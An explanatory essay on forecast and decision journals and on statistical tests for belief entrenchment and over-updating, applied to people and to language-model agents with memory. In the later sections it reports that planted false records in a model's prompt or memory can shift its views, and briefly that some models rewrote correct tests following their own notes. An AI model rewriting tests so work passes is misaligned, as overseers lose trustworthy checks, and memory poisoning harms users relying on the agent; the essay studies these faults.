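The simplest method is a forecast log, in which the forecaster writes down a statement that will turn out true or false by a given date, adds a probability, and does not change old entries. A forecaster who remembers having been nearly right sees nothing to correct, and Clearer Moves' web guide *Hindsight Bias and Calibration* cites Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015) for the view that hindsight bias is one of the main reasons people often fail to improve as forecasters.

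A decision journal also records what the writer decided, which alternatives she rejected and what she expected to happen, so a later reader can judge the decision by what she knew at the time. Fischhoff warns that people who know the outcome tend to mistake bad luck for incompetence, and a journal gives the writer some defence against that.

Some people keep a list of past mistakes instead. It is easy to maintain, but they choose the items after learning how things went. By then, sensible decisions that turned out badly look like mistakes, and bad decisions that turned out well don't make the list. The list also omits successes, so nobody can calculate an error rate from it. It is more useful when each item refers to a record written before the outcome.

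Scientists have a formal version called preregistration. Before collecting data, or at least before looking at them, researchers file a dated description of their hypothesis and planned analysis with a public registry. They can still explore the data afterwards, but readers can tell which results they predicted. Seda and colleagues preregistered their replication of Fischhoff, so they could not easily claim they had expected it to fail. Preregistration only works if someone compares the finished paper with the plan, and a vague plan leaves plenty of room for reinterpretation.

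### One entry, three revisions

Suppose that the manager of the refund desk starts a journal. In June the agent made 24 mistaken refunds, and from 1 July it has to open the billing system before it pays. She writes: "The agent will make fewer than ten mistaken refunds in July, by the accounts department's count." She then revises her credence three times:

| Date | Credence | Reason | What would change her mind |
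|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July | 0.60 | The agent now has to check the billing system | Four or more mistakes in the first week |
| 8 July | 0.82 | Only one mistake so far | A sign that the agent can skip the check |
| 15 July | 0.53 | Four mistakes in one day, when the billing system was down and the agent paid anyway | A week without mistakes after the repair |
| 24 July | 0.87 | No mistakes since the repair | Another failure of the billing system |

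She judges that a first week with one mistake is three times as likely if the month will end below ten as if it won't, so her odds rise from 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 to 4.5, a credence of 0.82. She thinks the bad day is four times as likely if the month will end at ten or more, which lowers the odds to 1.125. The quiet period is six times as likely if the month will end below ten, which raises the odds to 6.75.

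The final count is seven, so the statement was true. The Brier score for a single forecast is (p − o)², where p is the credence and o is 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. Her last entry scores (0.87 − 1)² = 0.017. That is flattering, because by 24 July most of the month was over. Scoring the credence that stood on each day of July and taking the average is fairer:

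(7 × 0.160 + 7 × 0.032 + 9 × 0.221 + 8 × 0.017) / 31 ≈ 0.11

The Brier score also gives her no reason to exaggerate. If her real credence is 0.8 and she writes 0.8, she can expect a score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If she writes 1 to look decisive, she can expect a worse score of 0.20.

One score is weak evidence of how good her judgment is. Her worst entry was the 0.53 of 15 July, but it may have been sensible given what she knew that day. After about a hundred forecasts, she could check whether the statements she had put at about 0.8 came true about 80 percent of the time.

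Without the journal, the manager would be most likely to forget the middle of the table. Suppose she hired a temporary clerk on 15 July to check refunds by hand. In August, everyone knows that the agent made only seven mistakes, and the clerk looks like a waste of money. Even the manager may remember being fairly confident all month. The journal entry shows that when she hired the clerk, she thought the chance of success was barely better than even.

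### Do notes made beforehand protect memory?

Warning people about hindsight bias seems to do little to reduce it. The online essay *Hindsight bias* describes an experiment about a city that had not prepared for a flood. Among people who knew the flood had happened, 57 percent judged the city negligent, and an explicit warning against hindsight lowered this only to 56 percent.

Writing something down at the time may help more, but the evidence is mixed. Hell, Gigerenzer and colleagues (1988), in *Hindsight bias*, gave 59 German students 88 questions with numerical answers, such as the length of a hundred-mark note. For half of the questions, the students also wrote a few words explaining their estimate. They saw the correct answers either immediately or a week later, and at the end of that week tried to recall their estimates without looking back at them. For example, if a student guessed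 15 centimetres, learned that the answer was 15.9 and later remembered guessing 15.3, her memory would have moved a third of the way to the correct answer.

The typical movement ranged from 1 to 22 percent across conditions and was clearly smaller when students had written a reason. Offering a cash prize for accurate recall made no significant difference overall. Hell and colleagues could not tell whether thinking about the reason helped or the students had just spent longer on those questions.

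Hell and colleagues, however, describe an earlier experiment in which making notes did not reduce hindsight bias. In Davies (1987), *Reduction of hindsight bias by restoration of foresight perspective*, people read descriptions of psychology experiments, and half of them wrote down their thoughts, especially reasons for the possible results. Two weeks later they judged how likely each result had been beforehand, some of them knowing the result. Davies concluded that efforts to reduce the bias should concentrate on what people do after they learn the outcome.

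The results may conflict because the tasks differed. Hell's students had to recall a specific number they had written, while Davies's participants had to work out what they would have thought. A written reason may help with the first task but do little for the second.

Both experiments concern how note-taking affects memory, but a journal's owner can read the entry instead of relying on memory. Hell and colleagues mention an earlier finding that the bias disappeared when researchers told people that the "correct" answer had been wrong after all. The original judgment was evidently still in memory, but people did not retrieve it while they believed the new answer. Reading the old entry before judging the decision is a more practical way to recover the original judgment, and it takes place after the outcome, as Davies recommended. The entry can restore only what the writer recorded, so if she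 recorded credences but no reasons, she would have to reconstruct the reasons in hindsight.

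## How can a belief record reveal entrenchment?

The refund manager revised one forecast three times in July. If she keeps her journal for a year, or if the agent records its credences for every customer, she will have hundreds of revisions and can check them for belief entrenchment, the bias towards a view already held. She can learn little from a single revision, because someone who grows surer of a view may have found good evidence for it. But over many revisions, a rational reasoner's credences follow a rule that holds whatever the evidence is.

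### The martingale property

Before the refund agent searches its memory, its credence that a customer is on the annual plan is 0.6. With the figures assumed earlier, it will find a January note for 58 percent of customers, which raises its credence to 0.93. For the other 42 percent it will find nothing, which lowers its credence to 0.14. On average it ends up at

0.58 × 0.93 + 0.42 × 0.14 ≈ 0.60

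which is where it started. This is the martingale property: a rational reasoner's expected future credence equals its present one. The agent can predict that its credence will probably rise, and that it will move a long way. But the less likely fall is also the larger one, so the expected change is zero. If the agent expected to end up at 0.7 on average, it would already have a reason to be at 0.7, and it should revise before searching.

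The same applies when an agent reasons without new information. If it expects to be more confident in its view after an hour of reasoning, it should be more confident now.

### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, used this property to test language models without needing to know the right answers. They compare each revision with the credence before it (the prior) and fit a straight line. The slope is the score:

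score = Σ (revision × (prior − average prior)) / Σ (prior − average prior)²

Suppose an agent revises three credences, from 0.2 to 0.15, from 0.5 to 0.5, and from 0.8 to 0.85. The revisions are −0.05, 0 and 0.05, and the priors differ from their average by −0.3, 0 and 0.3. The score is

(0.015 + 0 + 0.015) / (0.09 + 0 + 0.09) = 0.03 / 0.18 ≈ 0.17

The agent became more confident in whatever it already leaned towards. If it had instead moved each credence back towards 0.5 by the same amount, the score would have been −0.17.

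He and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on three kinds of question. The models forecast events from the prediction sites Metaculus and Polymarket, judged opinions from r/ChangeMyView (a forum where people invite others to argue against them), and decided whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. They reasoned step by step (chain of thought) or debated a copy of themselves. Some were given no special instructions, some were prompted to consider that they might be wrong, and some were prompted to argue only for their existing belief.

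With chain of thought, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, question type and prompt had a positive score. These are the averages across models and prompts, calculated from the individual scores:

| Question type | Chain of thought | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| r/ChangeMyView | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Paper review | 0.06 | 0.14 |

He and colleagues report 0.086 for chain of thought on paper reviews, but that figure matches the individual scores only if one drops the minus signs from the three negative ones. All three came from the prompt to argue only for the existing belief, which should have increased entrenchment. Their conclusion that debate reduces entrenchment fits the first two rows of the table but not the third, although steps in a debate and steps in a chain of thought may not be comparable.

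The scores measure entrenchment per step of reasoning, so even small scores can compound. If the slope were 0.10 at every step and a credence of 0.5 did not change, a credence of 0.6 would rise to 0.76 after ten steps without any new evidence.

Telling a model to be critical hardly helped. The average score was 0.072 with the critical-thinking prompt and 0.075 with no prompt, a difference well within the margin of error.

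In forecasting, setups with Martingale Scores further from zero had worse Brier scores. With chain of thought, forecasts were slightly better than always answering 0.5 where the Martingale Score was near 0, and worse than that where it was about 0.04. He et al. describe this link as causal. It persisted when they controlled for the model and the prompt, but it is a correlation between setups. They did not find the link for paper reviews.

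A positive score does not always indicate entrenchment. If a model starts too cautiously, assigning a probability of 0.8 to statements that are true 90 percent of the time, then moving from 0.8 to 0.9 improves its forecasts but still produces a positive score. Since higher scores went with worse forecasts, excessive caution at the start is probably not the main explanation here.

### Noise and outside judges

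He and colleagues had GPT-4o read each piece of reasoning and fill in a probability after every step, rather than asking the models for their credences. They told GPT-4o to give its own assessment "as an independent third-party observer", so the scores measure how much the text would change a reader's credence, which may differ from how much the model's own credence changed. Other judges' ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.72 to 0.88, but those judges, including two people, were doing the same task. A company whose agent states its own credences would avoid this problem but would depend on the accuracy of those self-reports.

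Any measured credence also contains some random error, and this error biases the score. If a judge happens to put the prior too high, the next reading will tend to be lower, so the agent seems to have retreated from its view. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, derive the size of the effect for errors that are independent from one reading to the next:

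measured slope = (C − σ²) / (V + σ²)

Here C is the covariance of the true revisions with the true priors, V is the variance of the true priors, and σ² is the variance of the error. In the example with three credences, C is 0.01 and V is 0.06. An error with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a variance of 0.01, so the measured slope would be zero, hiding the entrenchment. This kind of noise reduces a positive slope, so it is unlikely to explain the positive scores that He and colleagues found.

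Akke and colleagues correct the bias by using the credence from one step earlier, whose error has nothing to do with the errors in the current revision:

corrected slope = Cov(revision, earlier credence) / Cov(prior, earlier credence)

They tested the correction on a simulated agent that followed Bayes' rule exactly but whose credences they measured with noise. The ordinary score was −0.035, and the corrected score was 0.002. The correction requires at least three dated credences for each belief, which is a good reason for a belief record to keep intermediate values.

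They then applied it to five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, that were choosing experiments in chemistry and biology. In one task, a model looked for the best combination of ingredients and conditions for a chemical reaction. After each batch of results, a second model read the first model's reasoning and estimated how likely the first model thought each option was to be part of the best combination. The corrected scores were negative, so the models overreacted to new results instead of holding on to their earlier views. This was true even when the researchers disguised the task so that the models could not use knowledge of chemistry. Beliefs moved about three times as far after the first batch as after later ones.

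This is compatible with the earlier result because He and colleagues studied models that were only reasoning, while Akke and colleagues studied models receiving data. The decibans experiment also found overlarge updates, in response to biological evidence. A model might well become more confident in a view while reasoning and then revise it too much when a new result arrives, but no one has shown this in the same models on the same task.

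### Faults that the score misses or confuses

An agent that never revises its beliefs has a Martingale Score of exactly zero, the same as a perfectly rational agent. The refund agent, for example, would score zero if it read every billing entry and ignored them all.

An agent that revises too little has a positive score. Suppose its credence is 0.8 and it consults a source that is right three times in four. If it gives the source full weight, it moves to 0.92 when the source agrees and 0.57 when it disagrees, and its expected credence is still 0.80. If it gives the source only half that weight in log-odds, it moves to 0.87 or 0.70, and its expected credence is 0.81. The agent discounts both results equally, but this protects its view because contrary evidence should have moved it furthest. A positive score therefore doesn't show whether an agent twists evidence in its favour or gives all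 evidence too little weight.

A steady drift in one direction also doesn't show up in the slope. If an agent moves from 0.2 to 0.25, from 0.5 to 0.55 and from 0.8 to 0.85, every revision is 0.05 and the slope is zero. To detect the drift, the company would also have to check the average revision. At a refund desk, for example, the agent could become more confident that customers are on the annual plan the longer they talk to it.

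Finally, an agent can follow Bayes' rule and still violate the martingale property. Suppose the refund agent assumes that 10 percent of customers who are off the annual plan have a January note, when 30 percent do. It will find notes more often than it expects, and its average credence will rise from 0.60 to 0.66. *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism* (Molavi, 2021) shows that the martingale property is a valid test of rational updating only if the reasoner has correct beliefs about how often each kind of evidence occurs. Without that requirement, Bayes' rule is compatible with any pattern of revisions, provided there are finitely many possibilities and each starts with a nonzero probability. He and colleagues cite Molavi for the stronger claim that the martingale property defines rational updating. A company would want to correct both a wrong assumption about old notes and bad reasoning,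 but the remedies differ.

### Movement and uncertainty

Someone can also change her mind too much. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, compare how far a person's credences move with how much certainty she gains. They define

movement = the sum of the squared changes in credence

uncertainty = p(1 − p)

For a rational reasoner, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Here is the calculation for the manager's July forecast, with the outcome added as a final credence of 1:

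| Change in credence | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 to 0.82 | 0.048 | 0.092 |
| 0.82 to 0.53 | 0.084 | −0.101 |
| 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.116 | 0.136 |
| 0.87 to 1 | 0.017 | 0.113 |
| Total | 0.265 | 0.240 |

She moved about 10 percent more than the fall in uncertainty, but this is not evidence against her, because the two quantities have to match only on average. Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with a person who watches two coin tosses and wants to know whether both will be heads. The person's credence starts at 1/4, so the initial uncertainty is 3/16. If the first coin is tails, the credence drops to 0, for a movement of 1/16. If it is heads, the credence rises to 1/2 and then goes to 0 or 1, for a total movement of 5/16. The person is perfectly rational, and the movement averages 3/16 even though it never equals 3/16 in any single case.

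A single series of credences can show that someone updates irrationally only if it is extremely erratic. For a credence that starts at 0.5, rational updating would produce movement above about 2.07 less than 5 percent of the time, and reaching that level takes eight or nine swings between 0.25 and 0.75. A single series can never show that someone moved too little. For example, suppose a politician will win unless he makes a gaffe, and he has an even chance of getting through a hundred days without one. If he makes none, an observer's credence that he will win correctly rises from 0.5 to 1 in tiny steps, with a total movement of about 0.003.

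Augenblick and Rabin suggest relying on the usual statistical test only once the total movement reaches 3, so the manager would need about a dozen forecasts like July's. Even then she would detect only large faults. In their simulations of a reasoner who gave each piece of evidence 85 percent of its proper weight in log-odds, the test caught the fault 13 percent of the time with ten series and 63 percent of the time with a hundred. The other tests they tried did far worse.

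Augenblick and Rabin also applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events. The forecasters' beliefs moved 20 percent more than their gain in certainty justified. Those whose beliefs moved too much in the first half of a year tended to repeat this in the second half, so the habit seems stable. Random reporting errors inflate movement by twice the variance of the error at each step, but Augenblick and Rabin calculate that these errors would have to be implausibly large to explain the result.

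Checking a forecaster's calibration may not reveal that she forgets everything except the latest clue. Her predictions can come true exactly as often as she says they will, even while her credence keeps swinging back and forth.

The movement test has blind spots of its own. For a change from p to q, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(2p − 1)(p − q)

This is positive when a credence moves back towards 0.5 and negative when it moves away. It is always zero when p is 0.5, so the test would not detect someone who moved from 0.5 to 0.75 every time. It would also not detect the steady drift in the last example, because the excess at 0.2 cancels the shortfall at 0.8. A reasoner who ignores all evidence would pass too if her first credences were about right.

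### When the strength of the evidence is known

Detecting a refusal to revise requires knowing how far the credence should have moved. This can be worked out with an ideal observer, a calculation that applies Bayes' rule to the same prior and evidence. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, made this calculation possible by giving models advice of a stated accuracy. A model chose between two possible latitudes for a city, and the researchers calculated its credence from the probabilities it assigned to the two answers. They then told it another model's answer and how often that model was right.

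Suppose the model has a credence of 0.75 in its answer and an adviser who is right 70 percent of the time disagrees. The ideal credence is

(0.3 × 0.75) / (0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.25) = 0.225 / 0.4 ≈ 0.56

so the model should become much less sure but keep its answer. If the adviser agrees, its credence should rise to 0.88.

Kumaran and colleagues divide the observed revision by the ideal one. A ratio of 1 means the model revised by the ideal amount, 0 means it ignored the advice, and anything above 1 means it overreacted. When Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, could not see its earlier answer, the average ratio was 1.1 for agreeing advice and 2.6 for opposing advice. At 2.6, the credence in the example would fall to about 0.26 and the model would change its answer.

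The formula for the ideal figure assumes that the adviser's errors are independent of the model's, but according to the prompt, both had trained on the same data. If they tend to make the same mistakes, the advice should count for less in either direction, and the model overreacted more than the ratio suggests.

An average ratio can also hide opposite errors. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. An agent with the same tendency could have an average ratio near 1 while overreacting to customers' remarks and underreacting to billing entries, so the company should calculate the ratio separately for each kind of evidence.

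When credences are unavailable, a simpler version uses only conclusions. *DERELAB* (2026) uses reasoning problems in which each new statement is known to strengthen the conclusion, weaken it or leave it unchanged. It measures confirmation bias by how much more accurately a model handles updates that agree with its current belief than updates that oppose it. Its anchoring rate is how often the model keeps its first conclusion after a series of updates that should have changed it.

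### Matching the test to the fault

| Fault | Martingale Score | Movement compared with fall in uncertainty | Revision compared with ideal observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased revision, in favour of the current view | Positive | Too little | Too small when evidence opposes the view, or too large when it agrees |
| Erratic revision, swinging too far each time | Negative | Too much | Too large in both directions |
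| Refusal to revise | Zero | Equal on average, if the first credences were accurate | Zero when it should not be |

A company can calculate the Martingale Score and run the movement test on the credences it already has, provided that it corrects for noise. To detect refusal, it needs cases where it knows how strong the evidence is. It could create test customers with an old "annual plan" note and a recent downgrade entry, then record the agent's credence before and after it reads the entry. With the weights assumed earlier, the credence should fall from 0.96 to 0.12. That drop is so large that a handful of test customers would reveal an agent that stayed near 0.96, whereas the statistical tests might find nothing wrong after thousands of real customers.

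## Does seeing its own record make a model more stubborn?

An agent whose credence stays near 0.96 after it reads the downgrade entry may be stubborn because it can see what it believed before, or it may be stubborn regardless. To find out, researchers have to give the same model the same evidence with and without its earlier answer. They can't do this with people, who remember what they said. A language model, however, usually has access to an earlier conversation only through the prompt, so researchers can record its first answer and then leave that answer out of the next prompt.

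### A model and its own first answer

Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma 3 12B about the latitudes of 2,000 cities, then asked again with advice from another model. The advising model was fictional, so they could make it agree, disagree or give no answer, and assign it any accuracy from 50 to 100 percent. When they repeated each question, half of the prompts showed Gemma its first answer, and the other half had "xx" in its place.

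| Advice | Changed its answer, first answer shown | Changed its answer, first answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 0% | Almost 0% |
| None | 0% | About 12% |
| Disagrees | 39.2% | 85.0% |
| Average | 13.1% | 32.5% |

(The figure of 12 percent follows from the averages.)

Some of this difference has little to do with stubbornness. When the model got no advice and couldn't see its first answer, it still switched in about 12 percent of cases, because its answers vary somewhat at random and it was unsure about many of the cities. Preventing those switches does no harm. The disagreement row is more worrying, because the model had a reason to reconsider but switched less than half as often when it could see its first answer.

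Seeing the answer also raised the model's credence in it by about 0.21, although the model had learned nothing about the city. This is choice-supportive bias, which is extra confidence in an answer because it is one's own.

Kumaran and colleagues tested a simpler explanation, that the model copied the answer without rereading the question. They asked it which of two numbers was even, a task it always got right, and in some prompts replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model changed the wrong answer 74.5 percent of the time but its own correct answer only 8.8 percent of the time. It was evidently reading the question, although it kept the wrong answer in about a quarter of cases.

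Another possibility is that models trust text in the prompt more than facts they learned in training. To test this, the researchers listed 400 invented cities and their latitudes in the prompt, so the model could look up every answer there. The bias remained: the model changed its answer in 17.2 percent of cases when its first answer was visible and 33.2 percent when it was hidden.

The bias disappeared when the researchers told Gemma that the first answer came from another model of similar size. Gemma then changed the answer 33.2 percent of the time when the answer was visible and 31.3 percent when it was hidden, a difference that could be due to chance. If anything, another model's answer should have had more influence than Gemma's own, because it is some evidence about the city, whereas Gemma's own answer adds nothing new. The comparison isn't perfect, though, because the prompt also said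 that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which may have led Gemma to give its answer less weight.

### The opposite fault

The same model gave too much weight to contrary advice, which moved it 2.6 times as far as it should have when its first answer was hidden. When the answer was visible, the advice moved it 2.0 times as far as it should have, after the researchers subtracted the boost from seeing the answer.

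Kumaran and colleagues also calculated how confident the model had to be to keep a hidden answer at least half the time when the adviser disagreed. An ideal reasoner would keep its answer whenever its credence was higher than the adviser's accuracy:

| Adviser's accuracy | Credence needed by an ideal reasoner | Credence needed by Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
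| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

An adviser who is right half the time on questions with two possible answers provides no information. Gemma still usually switched to such an adviser's answer unless its credence in its own answer was above 0.77.

The two faults partly cancel out when the model can see its first answer. After contrary advice, its credence in that answer was on average 0.09 too high when the answer was visible, but 0.30 too low when it was hidden. Without advice, hiding the answer was clearly better, with credence almost exactly right on average, rather than 0.21 too high. A company that hid an agent's old beliefs to make it more open-minded could therefore make it give in too easily when customers object.

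The researchers suggest that training on human feedback may have made models too deferential. But they point out that ordinary sycophancy would not explain the whole pattern, because a sycophantic model should also overreact to agreement, and this one hardly did.

### Newer models

Kumaran and colleagues found choice-supportive bias in all four models that could follow the advice:

| Model | Fall in changes of answer when the first answer was visible | Changed after disagreement, shown | Changed after disagreement, hidden |
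|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 19.4 points | 39.2% | 85.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.7 points | 39.2% | 73.8% |
| GPT-4o | 15.3 points | 83.8% | 87.9% |
| o1-preview | 24.5 points | 36.2% | 81.8% |

GPT-4o is an exception to the idea that a visible answer makes a model resist criticism. It followed contrary advice almost every time, whether or not its answer was visible, and showed the bias mainly when it received no advice. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025.

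More recently, in *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) tested eight models on 78 moral dilemmas, such as whether it is acceptable to break a promise to prevent serious harm. Each model first gave its view on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers then asked again, with a prompt that included a view the model had not preferred. Some prompts presented this view as the model's own ("Note that your previous answer was"), and others as something that some people find reasonable. A model counted as adopting the new view if it now gave that view a higher probability than its original view.

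GPT-4o adopted the view in 90 percent of cases when it was supposedly its own, but in only 29 percent when it was a suggestion. In a separate comparison of sources, it adopted 91 percent of views attributed to itself, 44 percent of those attributed to the user and 17 percent of those attributed to another AI. In a follow-up, the researchers asked again, repeating the planted line and adding an argument for the model's original view:

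| Model | Adopted a view presented as its own | Share of adopted views that survived the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 (7B) | 100% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 31% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 42% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 47% |
| Phi-4 | 18% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12% | 27% |

(The last column covers views that the models adopted under any wording.)

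Wang and Koch conclude that newer models are much less likely to adopt a planted view. This is broadly right, but the release dates don't fully match the pattern, since Phi-4 came out about a year before DeepSeek-V3.2. The gap between views attributed to the model itself and views attributed to another AI also shrank, to 5 points for GPT-5.4 and 27 for Qwen-3.7-Max.

The last column shows no such improvement. Wang and Koch interpret this as models defending a position because they have committed to it. However, the follow-up was a separate prompt that did not depend on the model remembering its choice, so it mainly measures whether the planted line influences the model more than an argument does. The way the researchers first presented the view made no clear difference to whether it survived. If that holds for every model, a view planted as the model's own would survive the argument in about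 23 percent of all cases for GPT-4o and 3 percent for GPT-5.4.

Moral dilemmas have no agreed answers, so these figures don't show that the models made mistakes. But many of the models accepted the false records planted by the researchers, much as people defended answers that researchers had secretly altered on their questionnaires. Anyone who can edit an agent's memory may be able to change its views in the same way.

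Newer models may also be less likely to change their views under pressure. In another experiment, Wang and Koch had three copies of a model argue with it. When all three disagreed with its first view, the two weakest models, Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5, changed their views in 91.5 percent of cases, compared with 41.5 percent for five more capable models. Without right answers to compare against, nobody can say how often the models should have changed their views.

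Recent models can still be misled by their own notes. In *The Memory Trap*, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 5 followed rules they had written for themselves and rewrote correct tests. Models may follow a recorded rule of conduct more closely than a recorded opinion, or those notes may have looked like reliable advice.

### A direction for commitment

An earlier answer can also affect the answers to other questions. *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) tested this in 22 models with public weights. Armstrong inserted "Yes" or "No" as the model's own reply to one question, such as whether chess is a sport, and then asked a related one, such as whether chess is physically demanding. In all but one model, whether the inserted reply was "Yes" or "No" changed the probability of a later "Yes" by 6 to 22 percentage points on average.

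Subtracting a model's activations after "No" from those after "Yes" and averaging the differences over questions gives a single direction. When Armstrong removed this direction from a band of layers, at most 17 percent of the earlier answer's effect remained in any model. In the models trained to follow instructions, removing a random direction left at least 75 percent of the effect.

Calling this a direction for stubbornness would be wrong. In Llama 3.1 8B, an earlier "Yes" made a later "Yes" more likely for only 19 percent of question pairs, and less likely for most of the rest. In one version of Qwen3 4B, the share rose from 12 to 81 percent when the prompt told the model that it was a helpful assistant rather than a survey respondent. The experiment also doesn't test whether a model sticks to an answer when someone asks the same question again.

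Removing the direction has side effects too. In another version of Qwen3 4B, removing it reversed about a third of the answers to single questions with no earlier answer in the prompt, so the direction also affects the model's general tendency to say yes or no. Given these results, a developer could still check whether an entry about a customer's plan changes an agent's view of whether she is trustworthy. The agent could come to trust her more or less, depending on the model and the prompt.

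### When an agent writes to its own store

In these experiments, the earlier answer appeared once in the prompt. An agent with a memory can read its old answer, repeat it, and store the repetition as a new entry.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this loop in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*. They gave an agent ten records of a figure for an invented company, nine of them with one digit changed. At each of 150 steps, the agent saw eight records drawn at random, answered a question about the figure, and added its answer to the store, from which nothing was deleted. They ran five models of modest size 44 times each.

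About 79 percent of the runs ended with a mostly false store, with rates from 68 percent for Gemma 3 27B to 100 percent for Qwen3 8B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended that way in all 20 of its runs. In most of the other runs, the model corrected the store, and few runs ended in between. For example, in two runs of Gemma 3 27B, the model first saw seven false records out of eight. In one run, it gave the true figure at the first step and in 148 of the 150 steps. In the other, it gave the false figure at the first step and never gave the true one.

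Believing nine records over one is reasonable if the records are independent, so these runs partly show models drawing a sensible conclusion from bad evidence. But in a smaller test with two models, about half of the runs ended with mostly false records even though only one of the ten was false at the start.

Models are less likely to repeat a false record when they already know the fact well. When the test used real capital cities instead of the invented company, models that saw only false records repeated the error in 71 percent of cases for the facts they knew least well and 41 percent for those they knew best.

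Checking a belief early helped more than checking it late. Chen and colleagues added 15 correct records during the 150 steps and varied only when they did so:

| When the correct records arrived | Runs that ended mostly false |
|---|---|
| At the start | 20% |
| Evenly spread | 33% |
| At the end | 40% |
| Never | 47% |

These figures come from 15 runs each and are too low, since a larger sample raised the last one to 79 percent. The three schedules ranked in the same order when the experiment was repeated with 220 runs each. Early entries matter most because the store is still small and the agent has not yet begun to repeat itself. Anthropic's replays of Mythos 5 showed a similar pattern. A warning in the notes before the harmful conduct began worked far better than evidence did afterwards.

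Another safeguard, which accepted a new answer only if it agreed with the majority, backfired. Stores that began mostly false ended about 99 percent false because the rule kept out corrections. Labels showing each record's source helped only if they were related to whether the records were true.

But the true record always remained in the store. When 90 percent of a store was false, four models gave the true figure 13 to 23 percent of the time on a single attempt. With eight attempts, each using a new random selection of records, they gave it at least once for 63 to 75 percent of the questions. Different answers from repeated searches of its memory are therefore a useful warning sign for an agent.

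An error can also survive direct contradiction. In an example from *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), an agent rewrote a summary of its situation after every action. It wrote that a metal pot contained an unknown substance, and kept that claim in the summary while repeatedly observing that the pot was empty. In one update, the agent corrected its location but left the claim about the pot. The claim eventually became vague and disappeared without being corrected. The researchers picked this single episode afterwards, so it doesn't show how common such errors are.

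### Lessons that recreate their own errors

Many agents store general lessons as well as facts. Suppose the refund agent concludes that anyone with a January note is on the annual plan. It pays refunds on that basis and records them as completed tasks. Even if the company deletes the lesson, the agent may infer it again from those tasks. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) calls this error reproduction.

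Their evidence that it happens is suggestive at best. They flagged lessons as suspect if the agent did worse on tasks where it used them. In most of six settings, new lessons were suspect more often, by up to 55 percentage points, if they came from tasks where the agent had used a suspect lesson. But the difficulty of the tasks could explain this, and the researchers say the result does not establish a cause.

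They have better evidence about what an agent should keep. They tested three models on household tasks, online shopping and simulated science experiments, with ten rounds of practice before the final test. These are the average success rates over the nine combinations:

| What the agent kept from earlier tasks | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
| Lessons only | 49.0% |
| Lessons and full records of past tasks | 49.3% |
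| Full records only | 53.5% |
| Full records, with lessons drawn up for each task and then discarded | 59.9% |

(The first figure is an average of the individual scores for ReAct, an agent without such a memory.)

Despite the paper's title, agents that kept lessons did better on average than agents that kept nothing, but lessons hurt performance in some cases. For example, Llama 4 Scout succeeded in 9.4 percent of the science tasks without memory, 20.0 percent with full records, and 7.2 percent with both records and lessons.

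Wang and colleagues also isolated the effect of storage. Their agents used the same kind of temporary lessons but either stored or discarded them afterwards. Discarding them raised success rates in all four settings, by 3.3 to 28 percentage points. The gains were larger for Llama 4 Scout than for Qwen3-Coder-Next, which already succeeded more often.

In a test on 30 programming tasks, the success rate was 23 percent without lessons, 40 percent with correct ones and 20 percent with wrong ones. Compared with having no lessons, that is about five more tasks solved with correct lessons and about one fewer with wrong ones. A company that banned stored lessons would therefore also lose the benefit of correct ones, unless its agent could work them out again whenever it needed them.

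### When memory corrects errors

Memory often makes agents more accurate. In the same comparison, Reflexion, an agent that writes down reflections on its earlier attempts, averaged 52.9 percent, while the agent without memory averaged 40.6 percent.

In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) found a smaller benefit on BIRD, a benchmark that asks models to turn questions into database queries. Accuracy was 52.4 percent without memory and 54.0 percent when the agent stored and graded its own attempts. The agent overrated some of its wrong answers and later treated them as good examples. When the researchers lowered the grades of suspect entries, without using the correct answers, accuracy rose to 56.9 percent.

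Asking a stronger model to grade the entries did not solve the problem in the memories they studied, because its mistakes overlapped too much with the agent's own. They argue that a useful check has to fail in different ways from the agent, as running a program or looking up a source does. At the refund desk, the agent should check an old entry against the billing system, because another language model's agreement with the January note would add very little evidence that the note is right.

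### How to consult a record without anchoring on it

As a precaution, the agent can judge the case afresh before it opens the record, and then reconcile the two judgments. Kumaran and colleagues tested the first step by hiding the model's earlier answer. This removed the unjustified boost in confidence, but the model still overreacted to criticism. They did not test the second step. Adding it might protect the agent against both faults, because the old entry could contain good evidence that the agent overlooked under pressure from an insistent customer.

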